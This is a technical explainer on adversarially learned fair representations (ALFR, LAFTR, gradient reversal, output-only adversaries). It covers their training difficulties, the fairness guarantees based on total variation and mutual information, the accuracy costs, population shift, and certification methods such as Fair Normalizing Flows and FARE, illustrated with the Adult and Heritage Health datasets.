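$$\min_\theta \max_\phi L(\theta, \phi)$$

The inner maximisation affects only D, because C and E don't involve the adversary. It finds the adversary that best predicts S from the current Z. The outer minimisation trains the encoder to make even this adversary predict badly, while the decoder and predictor still do well. With a perfect adversary, D would exceed its value for an uninformative Z by exactly the mutual information between Z and S. An imperfect adversary underestimates this mutual information, so D can be low even when Z still reveals S. The regularized regression used as a baseline for LFR also penalises mutual information, but between the prediction and S.

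As in LFR, the reconstruction and prediction terms keep the encoder from giving everyone the same Z. Edwards and Storkey suggest setting α to zero if nobody will reuse the representation for another task, and γ to zero if there is no particular task. Since only E involves Y, data from people with no recorded label can still help train the other parts.

They used the version without Y to remove text from photographs of faces. S records whether a photo has text on it, and the adversary takes the reconstructed image as input. The system learned to paint over the text plausibly, though with visible artifacts. Its training data did not include the same photo with and without text. LFR would do poorly on this task because it would have to build every face as a weighted average of a few template faces.

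How much an adversary can detect depends on its form. If it is a logistic regression on Z and the two groups have the same average Z, its best weight on every component is zero, so it would miss the difference between the groups in the two-prototype example, just as LFR's parity term does. A network with one hidden layer could compute how far the first component of Z is from 0.5 and separate the groups perfectly. Edwards and Storkey gave their adversary one to three hidden layers, while their predictor was only a logistic regression.

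### Alternating updates

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for each encoder, so Edwards and Storkey take turns. On one small batch of data they update the adversary, and on the next they update the other three networks:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta \nabla_\phi L \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$$

where η is the step size. The plus sign makes the adversary better at predicting S, and the minus sign makes Z less useful to it. (The pseudo-code in the paper swaps θ and φ on the left of the arrows, and it uses α for the step size as well as for the reconstruction weight.) In practice they replaced these plain steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

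### Predictability minimization and gradient reversal

Edwards and Storkey trace the adversarial approach to predictability minimization, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (Schmidhuber, 2019) describes an encoder that turns data such as an image into a list of code units, each between 0 and 1. A second network learns to predict each unit from all the others, while the encoder learns to maximise the prediction error. Ideally, the units become statistically independent of each other but still carry information about the data.

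In predictability minimization, the second network predicts part of the code, so the encoder can alter both the target and the information used to predict it. In ALFR, the second network predicts S, which is fixed, so the encoder can only remove information about S from the code.

The more direct inspiration was domain adaptation, where a model has to work on data that differs from its labelled training data. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of judging whether book reviews are positive when only film reviews have labels. The method trains a representation from which one network can predict whether a review is positive, but another cannot predict whether it is about a book or a film. ALFR is mostly the same method, with two groups of people in place of the two kinds of review. However, domain adaptation matches the distributions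 to improve accuracy on the unlabelled data, while in fair classification matching them is a goal in itself and may reduce accuracy.

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) describes a convenient alternative to training the encoder and adversary in turns, the gradient reversal layer. A neural network learns by computing its loss and passing gradients backwards, layer by layer, to work out how each parameter should change. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The adversary therefore learns to predict S as usual, while the reversed gradient trains the encoder to make S harder to predict. A standard optimiser can then train the whole model at once, and λ sets how much weight hiding S has in the encoder's training.

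Many later studies use this layer. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses it to implement all the fair representation methods it compares, including ALFR. So "ALFR" in a later paper may have the original loss but a different training procedure.

### Why training can stall or go in circles

Edwards and Storkey describe the balance between the adversary and the other networks as the key issue in training. If the adversary is too good, the encoder gets only a weak gradient. Suppose the adversary assigns a 99.9% probability of being in group 1 to someone who is in that group. The derivative of D with respect to the adversary's score, before conversion to a probability, is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001. At a probability of 50%, it would be 0.5, or 500 times larger. The encoder therefore gets the weakest signal about the people whose group the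 adversary predicts best. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey, warns that gradient reversal is vulnerable to this problem.

Ganin and colleagues point to a remedy from image generation: training the encoder with a different loss function that has a stronger gradient. For instance, the loss function could reward the encoder for raising the probability of the wrong group, and the derivative in the example would then have a size of 0.999.

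An adversary that is too weak causes the opposite problem. Its gradient is strong enough but has little to do with S, so following it changes Z without hiding S. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above, say, 90%, and the encoder's when it fell below, say, 60%, which sometimes improved results. The lower threshold has to account for group sizes. About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so an adversary that has learned nothing and always predicts "man" is right 67% of the time, and a 60% threshold would never pause the encoder.

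Even when the encoder and adversary are well matched, training may not converge. Suppose Z is a single number, equal to d/2 for everyone in group 1 and −d/2 for everyone in group 0, so S is hidden only when d = 0. The adversary has one weight, w, and estimates the probability of group 1 as σ(wZ). Training starts with d = 1 and w = 0. The adversary's updates raise w, because a higher Z indicates group 1, and the encoder's updates then lower d. But when d reaches 0, w is at its largest, so the encoder keeps lowering d, and Z becomes lower for group 1 than for group 0. The adversary's updates then lower w until it turns negative, which makes the encoder raise d again.

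With very small steps, w² + d² stays constant in this example, so the two networks circle the solution and never reach it. Variation within each group dampens the circling, while large simultaneous steps make it worse. Edwards and Storkey note that the solution of the minimax problem is a fixed point of their procedure, but they do not prove that training reaches it. In the example, d = 0 and w = 0 is also a fixed point. Schmidhuber points to proofs of convergence when the two networks learn at suitably different speeds, but these proofs guarantee only a locally stable equilibrium, which may not be the best one.

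### The adversary's training data

In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) asked how the choice of people used to train the adversary affects the result. They considered a website or company that knows S for only some of its users. The main model can learn from all users, but the adversary can learn only from those whose S is known.

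Their model for Adult had one hidden layer of 128 units, which served as Z. A predictor of income and an adversary for sex both took Z as input, the adversary through a gradient reversal layer. The two used separate streams of data, so the researchers could change the adversary's data without changing the predictor's. They varied its size from 500 to 4,000 people, as well as its mix of men and women and of incomes, and averaged 10 runs of each experiment. Without an adversary, the model had an accuracy of 82.3% and a parity gap of 19.1 points.

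Fairness improved much more when the adversary's data had equal numbers of men and women than when it had the same mix as Adult, and the results varied less between runs, but accuracy also fell further. The amount of data mattered less than this mix. In most cases, data on 500 people, about 1.5% of the training data, was enough for a clear effect. That's encouraging for anyone who has to pay to collect S, although an adversary trained repeatedly on the same 500 people might partly memorise them.

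The mix of incomes in the adversary's training data affects which kind of fairness it encourages. Beutel and colleagues argue that training the adversary on people with both values of Y moves the model towards demographic parity. If the adversary is trained only on people with Y = 1, the encoder has to hide S only among them, which pushes the two groups towards equal true positive rates, one of the two conditions of equalized odds. Training only on people with Y = 0 does the same for true negative rates. The experimental results largely matched this argument. Data from high earners did most to reduce the gap among high earners, and likewise for low earners, while a mix improved every measure.

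The argument about parity holds only if the adversary's data has the same base rates as the population. In the mixed condition, Beutel and colleagues used equal numbers of high and low earners. If the numbers were also equal within each sex, a representation that depended on sex only through income would look independent of S to the adversary. But if 30% of men and 11% of women in the population are high earners, a classifier built on that representation with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% would have a parity gap of 9.5 points.

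### Why unequal groups weaken cross-entropy

Suppose that Z is either 0 or 1, and that it equals 1 for 20% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. A vendor who selects everyone with Z = 1 gets a parity gap of 0.40 whatever the relative sizes of the groups, but the adversary's cross-entropy depends on those sizes.

| | Group 1 is half the data | Group 1 is a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Best cross-entropy without Z | 0.693 nats | 0.325 nats |
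| Best cross-entropy with Z | 0.607 nats | 0.292 nats |
| Reduction from knowing Z | 0.086 nats | 0.033 nats |
| Probability of group 1 if Z = 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Parity gap from selecting Z = 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The reduction is what the encoder can gain by hiding S. It is about 2.6 times smaller when group 1 is a tenth of the data, although the possible unfairness is the same. With the same β, training is therefore more likely to leave the gap in place when one group is small. A user could raise β to compensate, but would have to find the right value by trial and error.

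Averaging the cross-entropy within each group, and then across the two groups, removes this dependence and makes the reduction 0.086 in both columns. Drawing equal numbers from each group, as Beutel and colleagues did, has the same effect on average. So does weighting each person in inverse proportion to their group's share, as Zhao and colleagues do. Ganin and colleagues had already averaged within each domain in their formula, whereas Edwards and Storkey averaged over everyone.

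### LAFTR's loss

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, kept ALFR's four networks but replaced the cross-entropy as well as the pooled average. If h(Z) is the adversary's output, between 0 and 1, the adversary in LAFTR maximises

$$L_{Adv} = 1 - \underset{S=0}{\text{avg}}\,|h(Z) - 0| - \underset{S=1}{\text{avg}}\,|h(Z) - 1|$$

In the example, the adversary can output Z. Its average error is 0.2 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, so the objective is 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.40, whatever the relative sizes of the groups. An adversary that gives everyone the same answer gets 0. More generally, the formula simplifies to the average of h in group 1 minus its average in group 0, which is the parity gap that h would have as a classifier. Madras and colleagues base their theoretical guarantees on this connection.

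LAFTR's loss also behaves differently from cross-entropy when the gap is small. Suppose Z equals 1 for 38% of group 0 and 42% of group 1, so the gap is 0.04, a tenth of what it was. LAFTR's objective also falls to a tenth, but the reduction in cross-entropy, with equal groups, falls to about a hundredth, from 0.086 to 0.0008 nats. Training with cross-entropy therefore puts very little pressure on the encoder to remove the last few points of a gap, even with balanced data.

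Madras and colleagues argue for their loss with a more extreme example, in which 95% of people are in group 0. Z equals 1 for about 3% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. An adversary trained with cross-entropy never gives anyone more than a 40% chance of being in group 1, so with a cut-off of one half it would put everyone in group 0 and detect no difference between the groups. The group-averaged loss gives 0.37. The example somewhat overstates the problem with cross-entropy, because the encoder learns from the adversary's probabilities, not its final guesses. Knowing Z still reduces the cross-entropy by 0.03 nats, so the encoder gets a weak signal.

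Madras and colleagues acknowledge that the group-averaged loss can be hard to optimise with gradients. If the adversary gives someone in group 0 a 99.9% chance of being in group 1, the derivative with respect to the adversary's score is 0.999 for cross-entropy but only 0.001 for the absolute error, so an adversary trained on absolute error is slow to correct bad mistakes. Zhao and colleagues prefer weighted cross-entropy, arguing that it uses the data more efficiently and so trains a better adversary. The group averages can also be noisy. Madras and colleagues trained on batches of 64 people, so a group that makes up a tenth of the data would have only about six members in each batch.

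Weighting by group seems worth doing with either loss, since it fixes an obvious problem and has little downside. Absolute error measures the gap more faithfully than weighted cross-entropy, but it makes the adversary less reliable. Neither loss is clearly better in theory, so the choice between them is mostly an empirical question.

LAFTR also gives S to the decoder. In the toy data from the first section, where Z = u − S hides S completely, a decoder that receives only Z has to guess S to recover u. Its best guess is Z + 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. ALFR's reconstruction term therefore rewards the encoder for leaving some of S in Z. LAFTR's decoder can add S back and recover u exactly, which removes this conflict. The encoder can receive S too, and it did in the experiments on Adult. (Anyone comparing the two papers should note that in LAFTR α is the weight on prediction, β on reconstruction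 and γ on the adversary.)

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the loss averages the error within each of the four combinations of S and Y. In Madras and colleagues' explanation of the overall design, the predictor represents an indifferent vendor, who wants only accuracy, and the adversary represents one who wants to discriminate.

### An adversary that sees only the output

Zhang and colleagues train a single classifier and give the adversary only its predicted probability, not its yes-or-no decision, because gradients cannot pass through a cut-off. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label Y.

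Let W be the classifier's parameters, L_P its prediction loss and L_A the adversary's loss. The adversary takes ordinary steps to reduce L_A. The classifier's update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\left[\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A\right]$$

The first term in the brackets improves the predictions. The last term, scaled by α, makes S harder to predict from them. The middle term is the projection of the prediction gradient onto the adversary's gradient, and subtracting it removes the part of the prediction step that would change the adversary's loss.

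For example, suppose the classifier has two parameters, the prediction gradient is (3, 4), the adversary's gradient is (1, 0) and α is 1. Without the projection, the bracket is (3, 4) − (1, 0) = (2, 4). A step against it lowers the prediction loss by about 22η, but it also lowers the adversary's loss by about 2η, which makes S easier for the adversary to predict. The projection is (3, 0), and subtracting it as well gives (−1, 4). The prediction loss now falls by about 13η, and the adversary's loss rises by about η. A larger α would also have worked here, but the user would have to know in advance how large to make it.

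Training is still difficult with the projection. If the model has reached parity but could be more accurate without it, the adversary's gradient can be zero while the prediction gradient is not. The update then moves the model away from parity until the adversary detects the difference. Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", and report that poor settings make it diverge quickly. On the Adult dataset, where they aimed for equalized odds, their models often ended up closer to demographic parity. They improved training by increasing α with the square root of the number of steps and shrinking the classifier's step size in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

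The form of the adversary also matters. In the toy experiment, it was a logistic model of the classifier's output. Such a model can enforce only equal average scores, which was enough because u has the same spread in both groups. For the Adult dataset, Zhang and colleagues added a parameter that lets the adversary push the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1. The adversary can then approximate the decision at a cut-off of one half, but decisions at other cut-offs would be less protected.

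Training against an adversary that sees only the classifier's output produces one fair classifier and no reusable representation, because nothing discourages the classifier's internal layers from carrying S. Suppose a hidden layer contains u and S as separate numbers, and the final layer subtracts one from the other. The output is independent of S, so the adversary cannot recover S from it, but a vendor who received the hidden layer could read off everyone's group. The output is safe to share, but it is a single number fitted to one task. Madras and colleagues show that, with their loss and an ideal adversary, this method amounts to adding the parity gap to the prediction loss, which makes it closely related to the older regularized regressions. It may be enough for a bank that only wants to make its own loan decisions fairer.

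### The designs side by side

| | Form of Z | What the adversary sees | S needed at decision time? | Can others reuse Z? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | Weights on a few prototypes | No adversary; the loss compares average weights | Yes, in the full version | Yes |
| ALFR | Hidden layer of a neural network | Z | No | Yes, especially with the reconstruction term |
| LAFTR | Hidden layer of a neural network | Z, plus Y for equalized odds | Optional; the Adult experiments used it | Yes, especially with the reconstruction term |
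| Output-only adversary | None to release | Ŷ as a probability, plus Y for equalized odds | Usually, but not necessarily | No |

An encoder that doesn't need S is attractive where the law forbids using S or nobody has recorded it, but leaving S out can make the representation much less useful. In the toy data, an encoder that receives only u cannot compute u − S. It could still hide S from every adversary by outputting Z = |u − 0.5|, because the two groups' distributions of u are mirror images around 0.5. But candidates with u = 3 and u = −2 would then get the same Z, so a vendor could no longer tell the strongest candidates from the weakest. With more features, an encoder might preserve more information about ability by estimating S from the proxies and correcting for it. A regulator who chose ALFR to avoid using group membership could then end up with an encoder that infers it.

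## What the proofs guarantee

A regulator who releases Z cannot inspect every classifier that vendors will later build on it, so the useful theorems cover all such classifiers at once. If Z is exactly independent of S, every classifier that uses only Z satisfies demographic parity. If Z is only nearly independent of S, a single number bounds the parity gaps of all these classifiers, but it is hard to compute for a neural encoder.

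### When Z is independent of S

The proof of the exact case is short. A yes-or-no classifier that receives only Z accepts some representations and rejects the rest. Let A be the set it accepts. Then

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid S=0)=P(Z\in A\mid S=0)=P(Z\in A\mid S=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid S=1)$$

The middle step holds because Z is independent of S, so it has the same distribution in both groups and falls in any given set equally often in each. The result holds regardless of how or why the vendor chose A. Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, prove the same result from the data-processing inequality, under which processing Z cannot add information about S.

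Conversely, if Z has different distributions in the two groups, some set A has a different probability in each, and a vendor who accepts exactly the people whose Z falls in A violates parity. A regulator who wants protection against every vendor therefore needs Z to be fully independent of group membership.

### When Z is nearly independent of S

The total variation distance between the two groups' representations is the largest difference in probability that any set can have:

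$$TV=\max_A\left|P(Z\in A\mid S=1)-P(Z\in A\mid S=0)\right|$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of falling in any one set of Z values. It is 0 when the groups' distributions of Z match and 1 when Z reveals everyone's group. A classifier's parity gap is the difference for the set it accepts, so the gap is at most TV. A classifier that accepts the set with the largest difference has a gap of exactly TV, so no smaller limit holds for every classifier.

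In the toy data from the first section, deleting S left u, which follows N(0,2) in group 0 and N(1,2) in group 1. The two densities cross at 0.5, and accepting everyone above that point selects 36% of group 0 and 64% of group 1, so TV is about 0.28. The plain rule, with its cutoff at 0, had a gap of 26 points, close to the largest gap any vendor could produce from u.

When Z takes finitely many values, TV is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' probabilities. For an LFR prototype drawn at random, TV is half the parity term L_z. The small differences in average weights that Zemel and colleagues measured on Adult therefore limit the gap to 1.4 points if there are 10 prototypes. This limit does not apply to the full list of weights, for which TV is 1 in the two-prototype example.

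TV also has a meaning in terms of attacks. Suppose an attacker guesses group 1 whenever Z is in A. The attacker's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies within the two groups, is

$$BA=\tfrac12\left[P(Z\notin A\mid S=0)+P(Z\in A\mid S=1)\right]=\tfrac12\left[1+P(Z\in A\mid S=1)-P(Z\in A\mid S=0)\right]$$

The best possible attacker therefore has a balanced accuracy (BA) of (1 + TV)/2, and every classifier's parity gap is at most 2BA − 1. The gap can be as large as 0.10 if the best attacker reaches 55%, 0.20 at 60% and 0.80 at 90%. Plain accuracy would be misleading here because always guessing the larger group can score well above 50%, even though its balanced accuracy is exactly 50%.

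### The theorems behind ALFR and LAFTR

Edwards and Storkey proved a version of this bound for a limited family of classifiers, H, such as all networks of a certain size. For each classifier in H, the family must include the one that gives the opposite outputs. The H-divergence is twice the largest gap that any classifier in H achieves on the two groups' representations, so no classifier in H can have a gap larger than half the H-divergence. The bound does not cover a vendor who uses a classifier outside H.

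Their bound applies to the sample in hand. To extend it to the population, they quote a result that adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

to the divergence, where m is the number of people sampled from each group, d is the VC dimension of H (a measure of how flexible the family is) and 1 − δ is the confidence level. A linear classifier on 100 numbers has d = 101. With 10,000 people from each group and 95% confidence, the extra term raises the limit on the gap by about 16 points. With d = 5,000, which is modest for a neural network, the limit exceeds 1 and is useless.

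Madras and colleagues proved for LAFTR that no classifier on Z can have a parity gap larger than the highest value an adversary can reach on their group-averaged objective. Suppose a classifier accepts a larger share of group 0 than of group 1. An adversary could copy it, guessing group 0 for everyone the classifier accepts and group 1 for everyone else. This adversary's objective would equal the classifier's gap, and the best adversary does at least as well. The highest value equals TV, so this is the same bound as before. If the adversary also receives Y, its highest objective is an upper bound on the sum of the differences between the groups' false positive rates and between their false negative rates.

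ALFR's cross-entropy measures mutual information, which limits the gap less directly. As Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) point out in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, the data-processing inequality shows only that Ŷ contains no more information about S than Z does. It leaves open how large a gap that information allows. They proved that the largest possible gap shrinks steadily as the mutual information falls. A simple form of such a limit follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates information to total variation:

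$$\text{parity gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{I(Z;S)}{2\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

Here I(Z;S) is the mutual information in nats and π is group 1's share of the population. If the groups are equal in size, mutual information of 0.02 nats limits the gap to 0.20. If group 1 is a tenth of the population, the limit rises to 0.33, which is another reason to weight the adversary's loss by group.

### Why the adversary from training is not enough

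All these limits require the best possible adversary or the true mutual information. Training finds an adversary that may not be the best, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV, while the guarantees need an upper bound. If this adversary has a balanced accuracy of 55%, TV is at least 0.10, but it would be 0.80 if the best possible adversary reached 90%.

Edwards and Storkey call it unrealistic to expect to train the adversary to a global optimum, and Madras and colleagues warn that a data owner with a weak adversary will underestimate how unfair a malicious vendor could be. This is also why Madras and colleagues give the adversary the representation Z instead of the classifier's output. An adversary that sees Z can compute the output, so it is at least as powerful as one that sees only the output.

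*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) tests adversarial training on a problem with a simple solution. Each person is a point in the plane. Group 0 clusters around (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 around (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is 1 if the two coordinates have the same sign. Multiplying group 1's coordinates by −1 moves its clusters exactly onto group 0's, and the sign of the first coordinate then predicts the label almost perfectly. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, adversarial training rarely found a representation that hid the group.

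They also trained LAFTR on Adult with an adversary that had a single hidden layer of eight units. Adversaries of this kind recovered sex from the representation with 72% accuracy, but a network with three layers of 200 units reached 85%. If these are balanced accuracies, as the comparison with their own bound implies, they correspond to parity gaps of 44 and 69 points. Using the smaller network's result in LAFTR's theorem would therefore have set the limit on the parity gap 25 points too low.

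The theorems are still a good reason to train against a strong adversary, but they don't make low adversary accuracy a guarantee. In this respect, a trained LAFTR encoder has no more formal protection than LFR's list of weights.

### The cost in accuracy

Demographic parity limits accuracy when base rates differ between groups. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower bound on the resulting error that applies to any classifier, with or without a learned representation.

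Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' base rates, r₀ and r₁ their selection rates, and e₀ and e₁ their error rates. If 30% of a group has a positive label and the classifier selects 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general, e₀ ≥ |p₀ − r₀| and e₁ ≥ |p₁ − r₁|. The path from p₀ to p₁ through r₀ and r₁ cannot be shorter than the direct distance, so

$$|p_0-p_1|\le|p_0-r_0|+|r_0-r_1|+|r_1-p_1|\le e_0+\text{parity gap}+e_1$$

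Rearranging gives the result:

$$e_0+e_1\ge|p_0-p_1|-\text{parity gap}$$

At exact parity, at least one group must have an error rate of half the difference in base rates or more.

In Zhao and Gordon's version of Adult, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, a difference of 19.7 points. With exact parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 19.7%, so one of them must be at least 9.85%. Overall error can be lower. A classifier could achieve parity by classifying every man correctly and wrongly labeling 19.7% of the women as high earners. Because women are 32.7% of the data, its overall error would be only 6.4%. The theorem thus allows over 93% accuracy at exact parity, well above what ordinary models achieve on Adult without a fairness constraint.

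Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on the Adult dataset with and without an adversary. The last column in the table shows the result of applying their formula to each measured gap.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group error rates | Parity gap | Minimum possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points | 0.7% |
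| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 8.4% |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 16.5% |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 16.9% |

Raising the weight from zero to 5 reduced the gap by 15.7 points and added less than one point of overall error. The theorem's minimum for total error also rose by 15.7 points, but the network's errors were already well above it. The theorem doesn't predict how much error parity will add to a model that is already imperfect. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by only 0.4 points. The minimum hardly changed, so the extra error probably came from an excessive penalty that destroyed useful information.

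The same work also proves a more positive result, that a representation that hides S tends to equalise the groups' overall error rates if the labels are not too noisy and the best decision rule is similar in both groups. The effect was small on Adult, where the difference in error rates was 11.5 points without an adversary, 10.6 with an adversary weight of 5 and 11.2 with a weight of 50. Zhao and Gordon attribute this to noise and to different best rules for men and women.

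Whether this counts against parity depends on the labels, because an "error" here means a disagreement with the recorded Y. Suppose 30% of men and 30% of women are good at a job, but past managers failed to recognise a third of the good women. The recorded base rates are then 30% and 20%. A classifier that identified every good worker correctly would satisfy parity but disagree with the records for 10% of women. Its error rates for the two groups would sum to 10%, the minimum the theorem allows. An employer who measured accuracy against the records would count corrections of the managers' mistakes as errors.

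Adult is a harder case because its label records what people actually earn. The extra errors harm a lender who wants to know whether a borrower can afford the repayments. They matter less to an employer who uses income to estimate talent but believes unequal pay has made it a poor measure of it.

### When the population changes

The inheritance theorem assumes that Z is independent of S among the people the vendor will classify. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proved that no useful representation can keep its guarantee for every possible population.

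Only a constant representation guarantees demographic parity for every population. Any representation that distinguishes between people allows a classifier that doesn't give everyone the same decision. Such a classifier must accept someone in one group and reject someone in the other. (If everyone in group 0 gets the same decision, someone in group 1 gets the opposite one. If group 0 gets both decisions, anyone from group 1 can be paired with a person from group 0 who gets the opposite decision.) In a population where half the people are like the accepted person and half are like the rejected one, the classifier accepts all of one group and none of the other, so the parity gap is 1.

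This is consistent with the positive results. Lechner and colleagues explain that earlier papers assume, often implicitly, that the designer has access to the distribution that will be used to evaluate fairness. They argue that this assumption is rarely realistic, since applicants differ between university programmes and from year to year, and borrowers differ between branches of a bank.

One of their illustrations is weaker than the theorem. It has a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. Demographic parity compares the groups' rates of positive decisions, so a change in their relative sizes alone does not affect it. The guarantee fails when the mix of people within a group changes.

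In the toy data, for example, Z = u − S follows N(0,2) in both groups. Suppose a new lender attracts group 1 applicants whose average ability is half a unit higher than before, while group 0's applicants stay the same. The same encoder and the same cutoff of 0 now select 50% of group 0 and 64% of group 1, a gap of 14 points.

The worst case in the proof is extreme, and smaller changes weaken the guarantee less. If the distribution of Z shifts by a total variation (TV) distance of at most a in one group and b in the other, the limit on the parity gap rises by at most a + b. A regulator could monitor these shifts by checking representations of recent applicants, provided somebody still records S. Changing only the label Y doesn't affect the guarantee, because neither the TV distance nor the parity gap depends on Y. One representation can therefore support parity for many tasks, as long as they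 concern the same population.

Equalized odds is more restrictive even when the population stays the same. Lechner and colleagues show that if two tasks have different labels (and one set isn't the reverse of the other), and the groups' base rates differ in at least one task, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and also guarantee that every classifier satisfies equalized odds on both. A perfect classifier for either task can also be used for the other, and requiring equal error rates across groups in both cases would force the groups' base rates to be equal. A regulator who wants equalized odds must therefore know the task in advance.

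### What a certificate needs

If the population is stable, the remaining problem is to find an upper limit on TV from a finite sample. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a practical certificate should do. It should hold with high probability for the regulator's particular sample, not only on average or as the sample grows without limit. It should assume nothing about the shape of the data or the vendor's model. It should also be computable on real data and give a value below 1, since every parity gap is at most 1 anyway. LAFTR's theorem fails the requirement that it be computable, because nobody can compute the best adversary's score for an ordinary neural encoder. The guarantees from Kairouz and colleagues are computable, but Jovanović and colleagues note that they are valid only when the data follow a mixture of normal distributions.

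### Fair Normalizing Flows

The best attacker guesses whichever group makes the observed Z more likely. Computing this guess requires the density of Z in each group. With an ordinary network, that density is intractable because many different inputs can produce the same Z.

Balunović and colleagues avoid the problem with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that one can run backwards. They train a separate flow for each group. For a flow f and an input density p, the density of Z is

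$$p_Z(z)=p\left(f^{-1}(z)\right)\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(z)}{\partial z}\right|$$

The second factor accounts for stretching. For example, if f doubles a single number, it halves the density. A single one-to-one encoder would keep all the information about S, but a separate encoder for each group can hide it, because each z could have come from one input in group 0 or another in group 1.

Training needs a smooth substitute for TV, so the method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the groups in both directions, which also limits TV. After training, Balunović and colleagues draw people from each group's density, encode them, apply the best attacker's rule and measure its success. By their formula, about 87,000 draws per group are enough to estimate TV to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

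For categorical data, the best one-to-one encoder can be derived directly. It ranks the possible records by how common they are in each group and matches records of equal rank across the groups. If three records have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% in group 0 and 20%, 50% and 30% in group 1, the matched distributions are identical. However, the matched records may have quite different labels. The method can instead match only records with the same predicted label, which improves accuracy but hides less about group membership. A parameter determines how often it uses each version.

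The main assumption is that the regulator knows the input densities. In their experiments, Balunović and colleagues had to estimate these with other models, after dropping uninformative features to make this easier. They prove that if each estimate is within ε/2 of the true density in total variation (TV), the true TV distance is at most ε above the computed one. But they acknowledge that ε is often intractable to calculate. The certificate is therefore rigorous only for the estimated population, though it plausibly holds for the real one.

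On Adult, the computed maximum attack accuracy was 61.1%, which limits every parity gap to 22 points. The trained attack reached 59.6%, so the limit held in this test and was fairly tight. Accuracy at predicting income was 84.4%, compared with 86.1% for LAFTR. The loss of accuracy was much larger on Crime, a dataset about US communities in which the label and the sensitive attribute are closely related. Reducing TV from 1.00 to 0.23 lowered accuracy from 85% to 69%.

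The certificate also holds for new tasks. On Heritage Health, an encoder trained to predict an index of patients' other illnesses reduced TV from 0.99 to 0.31. If a vendor then uses the representation to predict a diagnosis, the demographic parity gap is still at most 31 points.

### FARE

FARE doesn't need the densities because it restricts Z to a finite number of values. Its encoder is a decision tree that sorts people into k cells by their features, and everyone in a cell gets the same Z. Training favors splits that separate people by Y but keep the two groups mixed, and a parameter sets the balance between these criteria. In one six-cell tree trained on US census data, a cell contained everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science.

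With so few possible values, an attacker does best by guessing the group that is over-represented in each cell. The certificate estimates how well this strategy works and allows for sampling error in three steps.

1. It uses the training data to put a confidence interval around each group's share of the population.
2. It uses validation data, which played no part in building the tree, to find an upper limit on the attacker's success in each cell.
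3. It averages these limits over the people in the test data and adds a margin for the uncertainty about how common each cell is.

The chances of error in the three steps add up to 5%. If S* is the resulting limit on balanced accuracy, the certificate is 2S* − 1.

Suppose two groups are equally large and there are four cells, each with 2,500 people in the validation data and the same share of the test data. Two cells are evenly mixed, and in each of the other two, one group makes up 60%. The attacker is right 50% of the time in the first two cells and 60% in the others, for an average of 55% and a maximum gap of 0.10. With 40,000 training records and most of the 5% allotted to the second step, the procedure gives a certificate of about 0.17, which includes an allowance of 0.07 for sampling error.

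This allowance grows quickly with the number of cells. If the same 10,000 validation records fell into 100 cells of 100 people, the certificate would be about 0.36 even if every cell were evenly mixed. FARE therefore needs either a lot of data or a coarse representation, which loses information. Jovanović and colleagues found that the most accurate versions of FARE were up to 1.5 points less accurate than a model that used the original features.

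The three-step calculation that certifies FARE should also certify LFR if a regulator draws one prototype per person and releases nothing else. The FARE paper distinguishes the two methods because LFR assigns people to prototypes probabilistically, but the calculation needs only independent pairs of a cell and a group, and prototypes can take the place of cells. The calculation would not work if the regulator released each person's list of prototype weights, which can take infinitely many values.

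On Heritage Health, with age as S, a classifier trained on one FARE representation had 79.3% accuracy and a measured gap of 26.2 points. The representation's certificate was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 more classifiers of various types on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some had much larger gaps than the first classifier, but every gap was below 39.1 points.

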